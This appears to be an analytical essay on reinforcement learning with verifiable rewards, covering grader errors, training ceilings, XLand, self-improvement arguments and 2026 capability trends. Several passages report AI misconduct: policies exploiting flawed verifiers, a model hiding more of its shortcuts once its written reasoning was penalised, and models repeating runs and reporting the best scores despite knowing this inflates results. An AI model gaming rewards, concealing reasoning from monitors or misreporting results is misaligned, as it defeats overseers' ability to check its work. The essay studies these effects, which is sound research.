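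Moya and colleagues also tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The error was easy for the model to find because the researchers had first trained it on a mixture that included 30% wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and each prompt contained one such answer. The experiment therefore shows how strongly RLVR can amplify an existing fault, not how often this happens in practice.

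Their most important result is that collecting more data from the same verifier can't reveal its mistakes. A training program can record every prompt, response, reward and gradient, but this record would look the same whether the accepted responses were right or wrong, because true correctness never enters the calculation. Someone has to check some responses independently. In the digit task, the researchers used such audits to make known errors less likely without slowing the rise in reward. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses brought correctness to 95.2%, and auditing all of them brought it to 97.2%. These audits were always right, whereas audits of medical advice would be slower and sometimes wrong.

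Other defences help less than expected. One is to combine several judges, but by one estimate in Gupta and Joshi's review, nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent ones. Another is to retrain a judge on its known weaknesses. In one set of experiments this prevented every collapse, but a further search found new patterns that still fooled the judge between 9% and 31% of the time.

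Most of this evidence comes from short maths tasks, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model. Nobody in that literature has yet measured how grader errors affect agents trained on long tasks, where a policy has many more ways to find a weakness in the grader.

### Penalising written reasoning

Another possible defence is to read the policy's written reasoning and penalise any sign of a shortcut. Google estimated the effects of such penalties by analysing an existing training run.

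*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

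The run was small and not part of any released model. But in a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence about the cause. A penalty on what the model writes is itself a grader with a systematic error, since it misses any shortcut the model doesn't mention. The penalty also damages one of the best sources of evidence for an audit.

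### Which open-ended tasks a judge can grade

Research reports are a promising case because finding the right source for a claim can take hours, while a judge with web access can open the cited page and check it in seconds. This is a less exact form of the solve–verify gap. Without web access, the judge can assess only whether a claim sounds plausible, and the policy can learn to make unsupported claims sound plausible. Even with access, the judge may not notice that a report leaves out the most important study, because noticing the omission requires knowing the subject about as well as a good author does.

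Some parts of medical advice are similarly easier to grade than others. A judge can check a drug interaction against a reference book, but it is harder to establish whether an answer would suit a frightened patient. For fiction or strategy, there may be no standard except the judge's own taste, in which case training rewards whatever the judge overrates.

Judges may also be less accurate on difficult criteria than training requires. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with at least 92% accuracy improved a policy, while judges with 81% accuracy or less made it worse. In another, 18 judges scored between 56% and 85% on the harder half of the rubric criteria that judges disagreed about. The studies used different tasks, so the thresholds from the first may not apply to the second, but the results suggest that a judge should be tested on each kind of criterion before it supplies rewards.

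Developers can extend RLVR to the criteria on which judges and experts agree, and have experts read a sample of the highest-scoring responses. Dropping the other criteria makes the reward more reliable, but then nothing in the reward prevents the policy from getting worse on them as it learns to score well on the rest.

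## ScaleRL, XLand and the dispute over whether gains have a ceiling

People who claim that RLVR could improve models without limit may mean different things. A score on a fixed set of tasks can't pass 100%, but the set of tasks a model can solve could grow without limit. That growth might not make the model more useful, for example if it only learns to add longer and longer numbers. The boldest claim is that a model could keep getting better at valuable work with no new tasks, graders or data from people.

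The most careful measurements show how scores level off on fixed tasks. They also show that such a plateau is little evidence for or against the bolder claims.

### How scores level off on fixed problems

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question and combined the best existing methods into a training recipe called ScaleRL. In most of their experiments, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with repeated passes through a set of about 52,000 maths problems. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection. The researchers fitted a sigmoid to the model's scores on these problems, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise too fast to follow the curve.

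The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the scores in the second half stayed close to the curve. A forecast for Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, was also accurate when Khatri and colleagues extended the run from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Across three repeats of a shorter run, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 1.5 points either way, so they treat differences of less than two points as noise.

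The fitted ceiling depends heavily on the formula. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted that the long run would eventually reach 100% when the fit left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, but only 74% when it left out the first 5,000. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times. The fitting program only searched ceilings between 45% and 80%, but 64.5% is well inside that range.

These forecasts looked ahead by a factor of two or three in compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most training runs end long before their scores flatten, and that some researchers therefore use a simpler formula with no ceiling:

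R(C) = R0 + B · log(C/C_ref)

Here C_ref is a reference amount of compute, R0 is the score at C_ref, and B is the gain for each unit of the logarithm. Both formulas fitted the data almost perfectly. In maths, their forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute, but they were less reliable in coding and planning.

A good fit can't settle whether gains have a ceiling. In the made-up run from earlier, whose sigmoid rises from 40% towards a ceiling of 67%, the score is 49% at half a million rollouts, 53.5% at 1 million and 58% at 2 million. A formula that adds 4.5 points each time the number of rollouts doubles fits all three scores exactly. At 4 million rollouts it predicts 62.5%, while the true score is 61.6%, a difference well within the noise. At 16 million it predicts 71.5%, while the true score is 65.4%. The formula must fail at some point, because it would pass 100% at about 1.3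 billion rollouts, but a short run can't show where.

### What raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time to see whether each change affected the ceiling or only how fast the model approached it.

| Change | Fitted ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Much higher | Passed the small model's score with a sixth of the compute |
| Longer responses (from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | Higher | Slower at first |
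| More attempts in each update | Higher | Slower at first |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Rose from 52% to 61% | |
| Generating attempts without waiting for each update | About the same | Much faster |
| More attempts per problem, with fewer problems per update | About the same | About the same |

The programs that generate a model's attempts and those that compute its updates can round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This distorts the updates. A run with this fault levels off nine points lower, and someone looking only at the curve might conclude that the model had learned all it could from the problems.

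Switching from a popular variant of GRPO to CISPO, which limits each update differently, also raised the ceiling substantially. But when the researchers started from the full recipe and undid one choice at a time, the ceiling hardly moved. Going back to the GRPO variant, for example, mainly made training less efficient. The ceiling probably held because several of the improvements fix the same instability. A plateau in another team's run may therefore come from an unstable algorithm, a short response-length limit or a small model, and only sometimes from a lack of suitable tasks.

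Even the held-out score is an incomplete measure of progress. With small updates, it kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so they couldn't show that the model had stopped learning anything useful beyond that collection.

### Why the ceiling doesn't carry over to new tasks

The sigmoid describes a fixed model training on fixed data. Suppose that, at the end of a run, a model always solves 645 of its 1,000 training problems and never solves the other 355. Every group of rollouts now has identical rewards, so learning stops. If someone adds new problems that the model solves 5% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 56% chance of including at least one success. Learning resumes, and what the model learns may help it solve some of the 355. Similarly, a small model that had levelled off began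 improving again when it was trained on RLVE-Gym's environments.

Performance can still plateau when the set of tasks changes. Each new batch has its own ceiling, and the gains from successive batches may shrink. The ScaleRL curves can't show whether the gains shrink, because each run used a fixed set of problems.

### XLand: endless tasks in one simulated world

DeepMind had already tried training agents on an ever-changing set of tasks, without a language model. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates both the terrain and the games. A task consists of a world, a game and sometimes other players. One task might be to stand next to a yellow pyramid while an opponent tries to move it away. The simulator tracks the position of every object and player, so it can check exactly whether the goal has been met.

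DeepMind trained successive generations of agents. Each generation first learned from the best agent of the previous one, then improved further through reinforcement learning. An average score would have hidden complete failures on some games, so the researchers tracked results across the whole range of test tasks, including the worst, and revised this measure as the agents improved. The final agents had seen no human demonstrations, but did well on a wide range of games they hadn't trained on. They failed completely on only a small share, which people couldn't do either.

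The successor, AdA, had to learn new rules while playing. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how DeepMind added "production rules" that change what objects do. For example, a task might require the agent to hold a purple cube, which it can make by bringing a black pyramid and a yellow sphere together. The agent gets several trials and keeps its memory when the world resets between them. It can spend the first trial pushing objects together to see what happens, then go straight to the pyramid and sphere in the second. Its weights don't change between trials, so its ability to experiment comes from training.

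XLand is the best early evidence that variety produces general skills. AdA learned to experiment, which is a more general skill than solving any one game. But the new games used the same kinds of objects and the same physics as the old ones. The generator could produce a practically unlimited number of tasks, all within the subject matter DeepMind had built into it, so an agent could play in XLand forever without learning what a contract is or how to fix a program.

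### Worlds that a network has learned

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action, so an agent can practise inside it without a hand-built simulator. MuZero planned with a model it had learned from real games. DeepMind's Dreamer 4, from 2025, trained on recordings of Minecraft and practised inside its own predictions. It sometimes mined diamonds in the real game, which it had not played during training. Another DeepMind system, Genie 3, generates a 3D world from a written description and keeps it consistent for a few minutes.

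Producing new settings with these systems takes much less work than programming them, but the systems don't supply a sound grader. XLand's simulator could look up whether the agent was holding the cube, whereas a program that predicts only images needs another model to judge whether the goal has been met. The agent can also learn to exploit wrong predictions. If the network wrongly predicts that a locked door opens when the agent pushes it twice, the agent will learn to push doors twice. A network that learned from recordings also has little basis for predicting events unlike any in those recordings.

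### The argument for gains without end

Nesov argues that automated RLVR could improve models indefinitely, because posing a useful problem takes less skill than solving it. Someone working through a textbook notices questions they can't yet answer, and a model could turn such questions into training tasks. For example, a model reading about Fourier series, which build functions out of waves, might not know what value the series for a square wave takes where the wave jumps from −1 to 1. It could still state the question, and a program could add up the terms and find that the answer is 0. Practising on many such questions would prepare the model for the next chapter, where it would notice harder ones.

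As the model learns, it would then continue to pose problems it can't yet solve. Nesov's proposal requires only compute and a model that can choose its own lessons, not a better architecture or learning algorithm. Nesov considers choosing lessons a general skill that adapts to each subject as the model learns it.

Another participant in the discussion doubted this. Some parts of setting up training carry over between fields, such as noticing that a run has become unstable, but others seem to depend on the field, such as noticing that a model has learned a trick that works only because of a quirk in its environment. The participant was mainly unsure whether a model could build a course of training in a field where neither it nor its developers had much experience. Nesov replied that the model needs enough expertise to choose and state the puzzles, but does not yet need to be able to solve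 them.

That is easier than solving them, but harder than it sounds. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians have not proved it in the more than 160 years since. For most of that time it would have been useless as a training task, because every attempt would have failed. A good task has to be stated, set at the right difficulty and paired with a grader that accepts only correct answers. In textbook mathematics, a program can often do the grading. In medicine or management, writing the grader may take as much expertise as doing the work.

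Recent evidence suggests that models still have difficulty with this. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, which are much like training environments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the results useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Both statements can be true only if the bar is lower than real usefulness. Either way, models that can complete long programming tasks are only beginning to design good tests of them, so for now designing a good task may be harder than completing one.

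### When small steps add up to a limit

Even if a model can always set slightly harder tasks, its total progress may be limited. Suppose the first round of self-set tasks raises its ability by 10 points on some open-ended scale, and every later round adds 80% as much as the one before. The total gain approaches

10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 points

and never passes it, although every round brings some improvement. If every round adds 10 points, the gain has no limit. In between, the rounds might add 10, then 10/2, then 10/3, and so on. This total also grows without limit, but it takes about 12,400 rounds to reach 100 points. The argument from posing and solving shows that another step is possible. It says nothing about the size of the steps, which nobody has measured over many rounds on a wide range of work.

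The compute needed for each round also matters. If every round adds 10 points but needs twice as much compute as the last, having ten times as much compute allows only about three more rounds. The sceptical participant in Nesov's discussion expected compute to be the bottleneck, especially while models need far more practice than people to learn a new skill. On this view, developers could train a model to be good at any skill they choose, but not at all of them. Once one model has learned a skill that takes a lot of compute, others could pass work to it instead of learning the skill themselves, so rapid progress might be spread across many specialised models rather than appear in a single one.

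Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Developers could therefore increase such training about 27-fold before it used as much compute as pretraining. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the developer's total compute.

The policy also has to find its first success, and a proposer can supply easier steps only if it can roughly identify them. If neither model has a real chance of producing the idea needed for a missing step, more attempts at similar problems may not help.

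Errors in the graders could accumulate too. If each model writes the graders for its successor, and each generation's graders are 98% as reliable as the last, then after 34 generations they would be only half as reliable as at the start. A fixed check, such as Python or Lean, prevents this decay. Without one, people or real-world results must correct the graders from time to time over a long series of improvements.

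Finally, the tasks a model can set and check may diverge from the work people want done. Agents in XLand kept getting new games but no other kind of task. A model that chose its own training tasks from books and programs would cover a much wider range of subjects, but it would still get the least practice on work whose results are slow to arrive or hard to judge.

### Redwood Research's forecast

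Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argued that replacing poor training environments with good ones was unlikely to produce a sudden jump in AI progress, although some people expected one in 2025. The post agreed that better environments would matter a great deal over the next year or two, but argued that AI progress has always depended on a stream of hard-won improvements. Each looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and together they produce a fairly steady trend. According to the post, better environments had probably already driven part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements would mostly help the trend continue.

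Redwood Research also considered whether models would cross a threshold and start building high-quality environments for themselves. The effect should arrive gradually, because models can help people build mediocre environments, and then better ones, before they can build good ones alone. Redwood guessed that engineers take a few days to make a new class of good environments. To do the same, a model would need to complete 24-hour tasks about 80% of the time, which Redwood expected around 2028.

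Even if the automation of environment building advances gradually, output could rise sharply near the end. If people's time is the bottleneck and models do half of the work, the same people can build twice as many environments. At 90% they can build ten times as many, and at 99% a hundred times as many. The last few per cent of the work to be automated is probably quality control, which suppliers already describe as their bottleneck. Compute would soon become the next constraint, since a laboratory still has to train on the environments it builds. This arithmetic doesn't show that a sharp rise is near, but it weakens the inference from slow progress now to slow progress later.

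### The forecast against the evidence of 2026

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. Redwood Research extrapolated the trend and projected that within three years models would complete month-long tasks that are self-contained and easy to check. A month is about 170 working hours, so going from a one-hour horizon in March 2025 to a month-long one in the second half of 2028 takes 7.4 doublings, or one every 5.7 months.

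Progress has been faster than the extrapolated path, which would have reached time horizons of about 11 or 12 hours by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

That comparison has a wide margin of error, partly because the longest tasks are new. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, enough to explain the whole difference between 27 hours and the extrapolated path. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the faster pace is better established than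 the 27-hour figure.

A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The recent growth is beyond this easier range, so it can't be dismissed as an effect of the time scale.

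*METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis from early 2026, had already estimated the growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of computing budgets. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate METR reported in November, so the slowdown had not begun by then.

Redwood's extrapolation underestimated the speed of progress. Its argument against a sudden jump has held up better, since the data show a faster trend but no obvious break when models started writing their own environments. The post also predicted that models would do better on easily checked tasks than in real work, and the evidence for that is now strong.

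OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that the company's researchers gave its agents. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The task length at which they succeeded about half the time, about three hours, is far below METR's 27 hours. The results also varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

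The gap looks larger at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal data with task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figures and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes, far short of the 24 hours that Redwood Research thought environment building would require.

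However, an 80% threshold is very sensitive to bad requests. If 15% of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible or badly described, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to score 80% overall. Researchers may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. The internal figures are better evidence about how useful today's agents are than about the hardest well-defined task they can do.

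### Models as researchers

A model that could invent better training methods might escape some of these limits, including the large amount of practice it needs for each skill. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether models can invent such methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new training method. Epoch AI compared their results with a human-written method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

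Sol's method achieved at most 35% of the human method's gains, and 15% after a correction for the extra time it took. It seems to have worked by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs and reported the best results, although their written reasoning indicated that this would inflate the scores. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. A system that used such results to choose its next training method would often adopt one that does nothing.

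Newer models that had probably seen the paper in pretraining also failed to match it, so part of the difficulty was carrying out a known idea. InnovationEval has so far compared models with only one paper, and a different method might have been easier to rediscover. Still, it is direct evidence that in 2026 models could not yet reliably improve their own training without close checking.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study of the company's internal evidence, was more favourable. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that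 would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the case is. The finding is compatible with InnovationEval, because models can greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the ideas and check the results.

### Why these trends don't isolate the effect of environments

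Developers changed the environments between any two models on METR's chart, but they also changed the pretraining data, model size, training algorithm and amount of reinforcement learning. Users also gave newer agents better tools and more time. A longer time horizon reflects all of these changes. OpenAI's internal success rates also combine the effects of many changes, and InnovationEval compares finished models without varying how developers trained them. Some of the research that AI speeds up at Anthropic may be building environments, but the published evidence doesn't show how much.

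Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and where developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. Better environments could explain this pattern, but so could using more compute on the old environments or adding more code and mathematics to pretraining.

A laboratory could separate these effects by training an old and a new base model on both its 2025 and its 2026 environments, with equal compute. Suppose the scores came out like this:

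| | 2025 environments | 2026 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 40 | 46 |
| New base model | 52 | 61 |

The new environments would add 6 points to the old model's score and 9 to the new model's, perhaps because the better model could succeed at more of the harder tasks. The share of the 21-point gain that came from environments would then depend on which model was used to measure it. To test whether gains can continue indefinitely, the laboratory would also need environments that models had written without help, and several further rounds in which each trained model wrote the next set. No laboratory has published such an experiment at the scale of a leading model.
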